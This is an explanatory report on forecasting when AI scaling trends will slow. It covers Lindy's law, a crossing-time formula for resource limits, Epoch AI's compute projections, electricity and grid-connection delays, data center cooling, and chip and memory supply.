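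Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a trend that nobody understands. The law says that such a trend will last about as long as it already has. Someone who passes a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect it to erupt in the next hour, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence to arrive just before such a long wait ended. If the present era of AI scaling began in 2019, the trend is seven years old and should last about seven more. Alexander puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

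That figure follows from a single assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. Let a be the trend's age and T its total length. The share already elapsed, a/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than a + s, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + s). The chance of this is

1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s)

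With a = 7 and s = 2, the result is 2/9, or 22%. Setting s equal to a gives 50%, so seven further years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long trends.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, start of the deep-learning boom | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
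| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, rise of reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

As Alexander states it, the rule depends on the time since a trend last changed shape. According to Epoch AI's evidence, the last change was in 2024, which favors the bottom row. But that change was an acceleration, and the rule applies to any change of shape, so a 50% chance that the present trend ends by 2028 includes the chance of another acceleration as well as a slowdown.

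The rule also doesn't account for ceilings. A quantity growing on a logistic curve at the pace of AI computing capacity goes from 1% of its ceiling to its inflection point in less than four years, regardless of how long it has already been growing. Sandberg and colleagues cite published criticism of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's older version of the rule and advise caution in applying it. Alexander offers the rule only for cases of true ignorance and prefers to model the process explicitly where possible. The rule is most useful for checking claims that a bend is imminent when no reason is given.

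### A checklist for a claimed fit

- Where does the inflection point fall? A date within a few months of the forecast, with a ceiling near twice the latest value, is what a logistic fit tends to produce whether or not a bend is near.
- Does the date hold when the analyst drops the last two or three data points? If the inflection point moves back by about as much as the data do, the fit has not located it.
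- On what scale did the analyst measure errors, and did every curve get the same treatment? Raw values give the newest and largest observations most of the weight.
- How well did the curve predict data it had not seen? The alternatives should include curves that slow down, hold steady and speed up.
- Are the newest results included? One omitted model can matter a great deal when the whole series has 15.
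- Could a change in measurement explain the bend? METR's January suite cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models.
- Does anything outside the data support the ceiling? Sandberg and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling, but they would trust it only if independent evidence had established the ceiling.
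- What result would show that the fit is wrong, and how soon could it arrive? For the June 2025 sigmoid, a time horizon clearly above 200 minutes was enough.

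## Turning a resource limit into a date

A forecaster cannot infer a ceiling from past growth and has to estimate it from other evidence. For physical inputs, this evidence includes known factory capacities, utilities' published expansion plans, and the rated power draw of each chip. For each input, the forecaster estimates the present supply, its growth rate, the share that one developer or the whole industry could obtain, and how much compute each unit supports. The limit starts to bind when demand catches up with supply.

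### The crossing-time formula

Let D be present demand for a resource and S the supply that AI developers could obtain, in the same unit. The gap between them is the headroom. If demand multiplies by gD each year and supply by gS, they meet after t years, when D × gD^t equals S × gS^t. Solving for t gives

t = ln(S/D) / ln(gD/gS)

Suppose demand is a tenth of supply and triples every year, while supply grows by a factor of 1.5. The ratio of demand to supply then doubles each year, so demand reaches supply in 3.3 years.

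| Case | Years until the limit binds |
|---|---|
| Demand a tenth of supply, growing 3x a year; supply growing 1.5x | 3.3 |
| Same, but supply is twice as large | 4.3 |
| Same as first, but demand grows 2.5x | 4.5 |
| Same as first, but supply grows 2x | 5.7 |
| Same as first, but demand grows 2x | 8.0 |

Doubling the estimate of supply moves the date back by only one year, and a tenfold error would move it by 3.3 years. A rough estimate of supply can therefore still give a useful date when demand is growing much faster. The growth rates need more care, especially when they are close together. If demand grew only 1.5-fold a year, as fast as supply, the limit would never bind.

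Growth doesn't stop at the crossing. Use of the resource can then grow only as fast as supply, so in the first case its doubling time jumps from about 8 months to about 20. The amount added per month falls by almost two-thirds, which makes the crossing an inflection point. But it is a temporary one if supply keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, because monthly additions pass their old peak about two and a half years later. A permanent inflection point requires the growth of supply itself to slow. (Real crossings are less abrupt, since prices rise as the headroom shrinks and some buyers drop out early.)

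The formula also shows that some dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. In the earlier example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and would need all of it after 5.6 years. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, matching the recent pace of quarterly additions, that would happen after 3.4 years. Epoch AI sees some signs that those additions have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

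### Epoch AI's 2024 study

The founding example of this method in AI is Epoch AI's August 2024 study of whether training compute, then growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate until 2030.

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts on its own and about 1,700 once servers, networking and cooling are included, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, the largest run of 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much compute, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI expected power demand to grow much less than that, for three reasons. Chips would do four times as many operations per watt, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency, and training runs would last three times as long, which saves no energy but spreads its use over more time. Dividing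 5,000 by the combined factor of 24 leaves roughly a 200-fold increase in power, to about 6 gigawatts.

On the supply side, Epoch AI put the capacity of all US data centers at about 40 gigawatts and expected it to grow 15% a year, to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Uses other than AI would take about 60, leaving 30 for AI, ten times the 3 gigawatts that AI data centers had at the end of 2023. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run, giving the run about 8 gigawatts, or 26% of AI capacity.

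A developer would thus need 6 gigawatts in 2030 and could obtain about 8. The crossing-time formula can use the same figures to estimate when demand will reach the available supply. At the start, a developer could obtain 26% of 3 gigawatts, about 29 times what Llama's cluster needed. If demand for power grows 2.4-fold a year and supply about 1.5-fold, demand reaches supply after 6.7 years, early in the 2030s.

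Epoch AI made similar estimates for chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays as chips exchange results during training). The ranges below are 80% intervals.

| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked data centers | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
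| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Set by how fast chips can communicate | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Considering all the constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, similar to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. But Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added capacity on a comparable scale before. Power could therefore be the first limit without being the one that holds growth back longest.

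The study covered what was technically possible and left open whether anyone would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Training compute has stayed close to the projected path so far. At about fourfold growth a year from Llama's level, the largest training run would reach around 8 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, lists an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month. That is the highest estimate in the database, but about half of the notable models there have none, including many of the newest leading ones.

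### The assumptions that matter most

The power available for AI is what other data center uses leave over, so it is very sensitive to total data center capacity. Epoch AI considered growth in US capacity of anywhere from 10% to 30% a year achievable. If other uses grow 8% a year, as assumed, 10% growth in the total leaves about 12 gigawatts for AI in 2030, while 30% growth leaves about 134 gigawatts, roughly eleven times as much.

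The share that one training run can obtain is also uncertain. Epoch AI derived its 80% by assuming that a developer uses as much compute to run last year's model as it used to train it, and that training compute grows fourfold a year. Training the new model then takes four units of compute for every unit that runs the old one, or 80% of the total. But by Epoch AI's own later figures, large developers use 60% to 80% of their compute for inference. If only the remaining 20% to 40% were available for training, the best-supplied company could have 2 to 4 gigawatts for it in 2030 instead of 8, too little for the projected run. Epoch AI assumed that a company could concentrate its chips on training when a large run began, which is possible but would leave fewer chips to serve paying customers.

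The power requirement also depends on how long the run lasts. If training still took 72 days, as it did for Llama, the 2030 run would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. If it took nine months, the run would need 4.5. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around 2027. Rather than train for longer than nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. But other reports suggest that the most advanced runs have settled at around two months, which would make the 6-gigawatt figure too low.

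For chips, the main uncertainty is production growth, which Epoch AI put between 30% and 100% a year. Over six years, production would grow fivefold at the low end of that range and 64-fold at the high end.

Within these ranges, optimistic assumptions about supply push the date back much further than pessimistic ones bring it forward, so a single date is a poor summary. Suppose that all the uncertainty about power comes from how fast supply grows. If the supply available to one run reaches 2 gigawatts in 2030, the limit binds after 4.6 years, around the end of 2028. If supply reaches 45 gigawatts and keeps growing at that rate, the formula gives 15.6 years. The later date is unrealistic as a forecast, because AI would by then need many times the present generating capacity of the United States.

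### Extrapolating to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, instead starts by assuming that trends will continue, then looks for strong reasons why they might not. If trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest models of 2025. It would need about 10 gigawatts of power and a cluster costing around $200 billion.

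The report finds three kinds of reason credible for growth to depart from the trend. Society could change how it treats AI, through a loss of investor confidence or tight regulation. Chips or energy could run short. Or the way AI is developed could change, most obviously if AI took over much of the research, which could speed growth up. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty because every other input depends on it. Spending plans supported the trend until about 2028, and revenue at AI companies was tripling each year.

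A footnote in the report is a reason for more caution. The computing power of all installed AI chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold. Epoch AI regarded this as sustainable because one run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the crossing-time formula puts the largest at 26% of installed capacity in 3.5 years, around early 2029, and at 100% two years later. At these growth rates, the 2030 run would need far more than the share Epoch AI had earlier thought one developer could obtain.

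Supply has since grown faster than the report assumed. The world's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling, the largest run would not reach the 26% share until about 2031. The trend could therefore plausibly continue to 2030, but that depends on chip supply continuing to grow faster than Epoch AI expected in 2025.

### Longer lead times

Both studies are about how much developers could build. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth will slow before it reaches any physical ceiling, because larger projects take longer and investors want to see results before paying for the next one. Nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase in compute would pay for itself, so investors are likely to fund a smaller increase, wait for the resulting models to earn money, and then decide again. Each round takes at least as long as the project's lead time, which grows with scale.

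| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

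In the table, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Growth at that pace would give it a cluster worth $1 trillion by about 2030. Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to push the date back to about 2035.

The delay is five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, because each round of investment takes longer than the last. Suppose each round multiplies compute by 2.2, the first takes a year, and rounds lengthen by a year for each tenfold increase. The fifth round then takes more than two years, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives after nine to ten years, close to Epoch AI's date. The result is sensitive to how much time each tenfold increase adds, and Epoch AI regards one year as a best guess. If each added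 only four months, a possibility it also mentions, the same calculation gives about 2032.

The argument applies to a developer's total compute, so the developer can postpone the effect on its models by giving training a larger share of that total. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years. For example, if the largest run used a quarter of a developer's compute and the total grew 2.2-fold a year, the run could grow fivefold a year for 1.7 years before it used all of the developer's compute. But taking compute from inference reduces revenue, and taking it from experiments slows the search for better algorithms.

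Lead times might also matter less than Epoch AI expects. If tests became good enough to predict a model's revenue, investors wouldn't have to wait for it. Builders can also move faster. xAI finished its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Governments could speed up permits, and developers can apply for them before funding is in place.

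So far the slowdown has not appeared in spending. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also found OpenAI's spending growing threefold a year. Both rates are faster than the 2.2-fold in the original argument. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

This is evidence against an early slowdown, but weaker than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. A developer that rents can skip the lead time by taking over capacity someone else has already built, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it rented all of Colossus 1. This works only while other companies have capacity to give up, and the industry as a whole can't skip the wait, so lead times should matter more for the leading developers as that capacity runs out. *Slowdown After 2028* also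 forecasts a sharp slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25.

### Common errors

S should include only operating capacity, but a common mistake is to count announced capacity as well. In 2024, power projects totaling 1,480 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the US grid, more than the country's installed capacity of about 1,200, but developers withdraw most such projects. Even finished chips don't start running immediately. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. If demand grows fourfold a year and supply threefold, using 20 million instead of 12 million as the present supply puts the limit 1.8 years too late. Construction plans can help estimate gS, after a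 discount for projects that will be late or never finished.

Forecasters also confuse the largest training run with a developer's total compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that developers also use compute for experiments, for generating training data and for models they never release. The two quantities can grow at different rates. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each, even though the company's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. Someone who inferred Anthropic's demand for chips from the size of those runs would have missed most of the growth in that demand. It is also a mistake to assume that a developer with plentiful compute can use all of it for a single run.

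The third error is to hold supply fixed while prices rise. Epoch AI did this deliberately in 2024 when it made the conservative choice to limit power to what utilities and independent analysts forecast. Yet its own figures suggest that developers could afford much more. An H100 cost about $30,000, and building and running enough gas generation to power it through a long training run would add at most about $6,000, or 20%. Epoch AI expected that percentage to rise to about 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were becoming energy-efficient. A buyer in that position would rather pay double for electricity than leave the chips idle.

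Higher prices can also redirect existing supply. In Epoch AI's main projection, about 20% of the most advanced silicon wafers go to AI chips. If TSMC, which makes most of these wafers, devoted all its advanced production to AI, the ceiling on training runs would rise about tenfold. Nvidia could plausibly outbid phone makers for some of that capacity. Outbidding other users for electricity would be harder because US regulators oversee what utilities charge.

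Supply responds more to price over longer periods. In 2024, a new transformer could take two years to arrive, a grid connection took five years on average, and a transmission line took about ten. A forecast for next year can therefore treat the supply of grid power as nearly fixed, since almost all the supply that will be added by then is already under construction, but a forecast for 2032 has to account for how much builders would add if developers offered them several times today's price.

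## Electric power, cooling and construction time

Electricity limits AI mainly because it takes time to bring power to a particular site. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The Delaware Valley Journal reports that China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. The power industry can easily build enough generation for AI at its present size. Developers can turn empty land into a working AI data center in under two years, but the equipment that connects and powers it often takes longer to obtain.

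### Present demand and the largest sites

All the world's data centers, for AI and everything else, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That averages 55 GW and is 1.7% of the 28,200 TWh of world electricity consumption given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030. Consumption at AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

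Demand is far above these averages in some regions. Data centers already use over a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) thinks their share could reach 41% to 59% by 2030.

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its IT power, meaning the power its computing hardware can draw, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

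According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, and the record for a site's power every ten months. That is 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year. The ratio of the two, 1.4, matches the 40% a year by which AI chips have improved in energy efficiency. An operator whose power supply stopped growing could therefore still add computing capacity by replacing old chips with new ones.

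The sites now under construction would not keep the record for power at a single site on trend. If that record kept doubling every ten months from its present level, it would reach about 3.6 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI tracks, should have about 2.3 GW by then. Epoch AI lists only projects where work has begun, so a larger one could still appear, but its builders would have to start soon.

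### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

A widely quoted forecast says that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI wrote with Epoch AI. The researchers made the same adjustments as in Epoch AI's 2024 study, this time to yearly growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

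In the past, training compute grew about fourfold a year, while runs lengthened by 26% and efficiency improved by 40%. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in run length and efficiency gives 4/(1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold annual growth in power, close to the 2.2-fold growth observed in training clusters.

The researchers assumed that compute would keep growing about 4.2-fold a year to 2030. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because many already lasted over 100 days and competition rewards quick releases. They expected efficiency to improve by 33% to 52% a year, with the higher figure assuming a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. They drew the three rates at random from these ranges many times and found that power would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. Power would then rise from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW)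 by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, with the central rate giving about 9 GW in 2030.

The upper end depends on developers buying bigger clusters when they can no longer lengthen their training runs. EPRI notes that they might instead accept slower growth in compute, which would keep power closer to its old trend and bring it to the lower end. The forecast also covers only what developers would want. Epoch AI says it did not model supply limits in detail, and EPRI considers it unclear whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030. Such a run would draw more power than the largest US power plant can generate, so a developer would probably spread it across several sites.

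The white paper's forecast for the whole industry already looks low. It assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected over 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 was three times the white paper's 2025 figure, though growth during the year explains part of the difference. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says AI data centers in the United States alone could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. For comparison, all US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

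### Queues and delivery times

A new site usually needs a grid connection, transformers to step the voltage down, and enough nearby generation and transmission for the extra load. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the IEA's findings, reports that transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), an article on the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that a data center takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation roughly twice as long. Training electricians is also slow, since an apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years.

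Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains why connecting to the grid takes so long. The grid operator first simulates the network at peak demand to see which lines and transformers the applicant's project would overload. It then estimates the cost of upgrades, and the applicant decides whether to go ahead. If an applicant drops out, the operator may have to repeat its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Applying costs little, so developers file speculative requests and sometimes apply at several locations for one project. The median power plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005.

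Large consumers join a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to the main Texas grid were requesting 143.5 GW, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers would need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned power. That would leave a quarter of the announced capacity. The largest planned site, Fermi America's 17 GW project in Amarillo, Texas, had no tenant and no buildings in April 2026, according to Energy Central. Construction is a better guide to future capacity than applications. Using satellite images,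 the IEA counts 93 large AI data centers under construction, which O'Sullivan says will need about 50 GW.

Generating capacity is also becoming scarce in some regions. PJM, which operates the largest US grid, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand, and the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. These shortages are at peak hours; in 2024, 42% of the capacity on the Texas grid went unused half the time.

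### Ways around the grid

Developers have several ways to avoid the wait, but those that are quick are hard to expand.

| Option | Main cost | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | 30% to 70% more generation than the site's demand | Months with turbines in hand, about 5 years for new orders | 15 to 27 GW by 2030 (IEA) |
| Batteries | Storage that runs down within hours | Quick to install beside a site | 20 to 25 GW by 2030 (IEA), with no net supply of energy |
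| Flexible demand | About 0.25% of a year's computing | Depends on grid rules more than construction | 76 GW in the United States (Ostrovsky) |
| Small nuclear reactors | High construction risk | Mostly after 2030 | 45 GW under contract (*The IEA Weighs in*) |
| Sites abroad | Political and military risk | Similar to US construction | Set by each country's grid |
| Orbit | Unknown | Exploratory | Unknown |

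On-site gas turbines have so far been the fastest way to power new data centers. When xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers on-site generation the most viable way to build 5-gigawatt clusters in the United States within five years.

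The IEA is more doubtful. Turbines break down and need maintenance, and a site without a grid connection has to cover those outages itself, so 1 GW of demand requires 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. That raises the cost and worsens the turbine shortage. Developers have proposed about 70 GW of on-site power, but only 5.6 GW was under construction when the IEA reported in the spring. Fuel is less of an obstacle. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favors gas, estimates that AI would require US gas output to rise by 10% to 20%, which the think tank considers technically feasible.

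Thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, so a site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. A battery absorbs those swings and can carry the site through a short peak, but the site still needs a power source to charge it.

Flexible demand makes use of grid capacity that sits idle outside peak hours. If US data centers cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the grid would recover 76 GW of spare capacity. That cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though most sites could spread it over more hours of partial reduction. Even this small loss of computing conflicts with what the industry usually promises. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* reports that the most common reliability standard allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year. EPRI has begun field trials of flexible data centers in North Carolina, Arizona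 and France with partners that include Google, Meta and Nvidia. Even if the trials succeed, flexibility can't replace a missing transformer or line at a particular site.

Nuclear contracts will do little to support AI growth this decade. The 45 GW under contract is for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* warns that new nuclear power carries substantial engineering, financial and logistical risk even if regulators remove every obstacle they control.

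AI data centers are already opening outside the United States. As of June, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. The 2028 figure is over half that of the largest US site planned for that date. But the IEA notes that combatants have attacked data centers in conflict zones, and Epoch AI warned in April that a prolonged closure of the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and Gulf investment in AI.

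Google is exploring a solar-powered data center in space. Sunlight is nearly constant in a suitable orbit, but there is no air or water to carry heat away, so the hardware has to radiate it. A surface at 60°C radiates a little over 600 watts per square meter. Radiating 1 GW would therefore take about 0.8 square kilometers of two-sided panels, which would have to be launched into orbit.

### Whether money can solve the problem

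Electricity is a small part of the cost of a whole site, as it is for a single H100. Works in Progress puts the cost of the Abilene site at well over $40 billion and its peak draw at 1.2 GW. If the buildings and equipment last five years on average, they cost at least $8 billion a year. Running the site at full power would use 10.5 TWh a year, which would cost about $740 million at an illustrative 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total yearly cost of the site and its power by about 8%.

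Each month of delay, by comparison, would waste part of the site's useful life worth about $670 million. On these figures, it would be worth paying double for a year of electricity to open the site five weeks sooner. The loss is smaller if the developer can use the chips elsewhere in the meantime, but the incentive to pay to open sooner is still strong.

A developer can get a turbine sooner by outbidding others, but that doesn't increase the number available to the whole industry. Output grows only when manufacturers expand, and *The IEA Weighs in* reports that they are expanding cautiously, with modest additions at existing factories and few new ones. If they expanded more and the AI boom ended, they would be left with surplus capacity.

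Whether delays slow growth depends on whether they are getting longer. If every project waits three years for power, today's capacity reflects the orders of three years ago and grows as fast as those orders did. Suppose orders grow at a continuous proportional rate g, and the wait lengthens by w years each year. Capacity then grows at

g(1 − w)

If orders multiply by 2.3 a year and the wait lengthens by three months each year, capacity multiplies by only 2.3^0.75, or about 1.9, a year. The median wait for US power plants lengthened by about two months a year between 2005 and 2023. If the wait for all data centers lengthened at that rate, 2.3-fold annual growth would fall to about 2-fold.

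Analysts disagree about how much power constrains AI now. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The growth of the largest sites since then supports Epoch AI's view, at least for the best-funded developers. China's experience does too, because abundant power there hasn't made up for a shortage of advanced chips. Fortune (2025) reported that visitors to China's AI hubs found people there regarded power as a "solved problem", yet Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

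The argument that developers can simply pay for more power becomes much weaker later in the decade. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while efficiency improves 1.4-fold, power has to grow 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, the world would have to add about 40 GW for AI in 2026, 100 GW in 2027, over 200 GW in 2028 and over 500 GW in 2029, which is more than all the generating capacity China connected in 2024. The 50 GW of large sites now under construction would cover only about a seventh of the additions required by the end of 2028. A turbine ordered today would arrive around 2031.

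The IEA's latest outlook projects much slower growth, with 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, over three-quarters of it for AI. Spread over five years, that is a little under 20 GW a year for AI, about what the industry added in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures. At that pace, AI's power capacity would grow linearly. Computing capacity would still grow as chips improved, but by roughly 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

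That forecast is probably too low, since the sites already under construction could alone supply around 20 GW a year. The IEA, whose solar forecasts were repeatedly too low, also sees potential for faster data center growth after 2030 as suppliers expand. But the present trend in power can hardly last through 2028. Growth is likely to slow to the pace that turbine makers, transformer makers and grid builders can sustain, and then pick up if they decide to expand.

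### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat. A coolant removes it by warming up as it flows past the hardware, and the flow it takes follows from the conservation of energy:

flow = heat / (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Water absorbs about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. Cooling a rack, or cabinet of servers, that draws 120 kilowatts with water that warms by 10°C therefore takes a flow of 120/(4.18 × 10), or about 2.9 kilograms (2.9 liters) a second.

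Air absorbs about a quarter as much heat per kilogram as water, and a cubic meter of it weighs only 1.2 kilograms. The same rack would need about 10 cubic meters of air a second, some 3,500 times the volume of water needed. To pass through a cabinet 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters high, that air would have to move through tightly packed electronics at about 30 kilometers an hour. Fan power also rises roughly with the cube of the flow. A 10-kilowatt rack needs only a twelfth as much air, which ordinary fans can supply.

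Operators have turned to liquid cooling as racks have become denser. The IEA says the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027, when one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. In the usual arrangement, according to Ostrovsky, coolant flows through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers, then passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

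Pumps, fans and refrigeration use electricity too. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total power divided by the power used by its computing hardware. EPRI gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centers. With a 1 GW grid connection, a site with a PUE of 1.4 can run 714 MW of computing hardware, while one with a PUE of 1.2 can run 833 MW. PUE cannot fall below 1, so a perfect site could run only 20% more hardware on the same connection than one with a PUE of 1.2. The record for site power grows by that much in less than three months.

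Most of the water that circulates through a site is reused in a closed loop. Sites consume water mainly in cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram removes about 2.4 megajoules, nearly 60 times as much as warming it by 10°C. The 120-kilowatt rack that circulates 2.9 liters a second would therefore lose only about 0.05 liters a second to evaporation, but a site that got rid of 1 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would consume about 36 million liters a day.

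Dry coolers save water by blowing outside air over sealed pipes, as a car's radiator does. They need more fan power and work less well in hot weather, when the air is closer to the coolant's temperature. Running the coolant warmer helps, because heat then flows outdoors without refrigeration on more days of the year. Operators can therefore use less water by using more electricity, or the reverse, so a shortage of one doesn't have to stop a project that has enough of the other.

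Cooling rarely limits how fast the whole industry grows, but it can delay particular sites. A chart of data center bottlenecks in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, but not cooling. A hall designed for air cooling needs new pipes and heat exchangers before it can house the latest racks, and sometimes stronger floors, because a full rack can weigh more than a pickup truck. Where water is scarce, a developer may have to redesign the cooling system or face local opposition. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes such protests in Johor, Malaysia, in February. A site with a tight grid connection has to reserve enough power for cooling on the hottest day of the year, when the grid usually has the least to spare.

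## The supply of AI chips and memory

Almost every advanced AI chip passes through a handful of factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors and joins them to memory, a step called packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. New factories take years to build, so whichever of processors, packaging and memory has the least capacity limits the number of finished chips. Packaging was the scarcest in late 2024 and memory in late 2025, and the most advanced processors became scarce in 2026.

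### From wafer to finished chip

Production starts with a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon on which a chip factory, or fab, prints circuits layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each finished wafer yields dozens of processors. Chipmakers name each process generation in nanometers (nm), and the leading AI chips use the 5 nm family or the newer 3 nm one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000 and that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity for both families.

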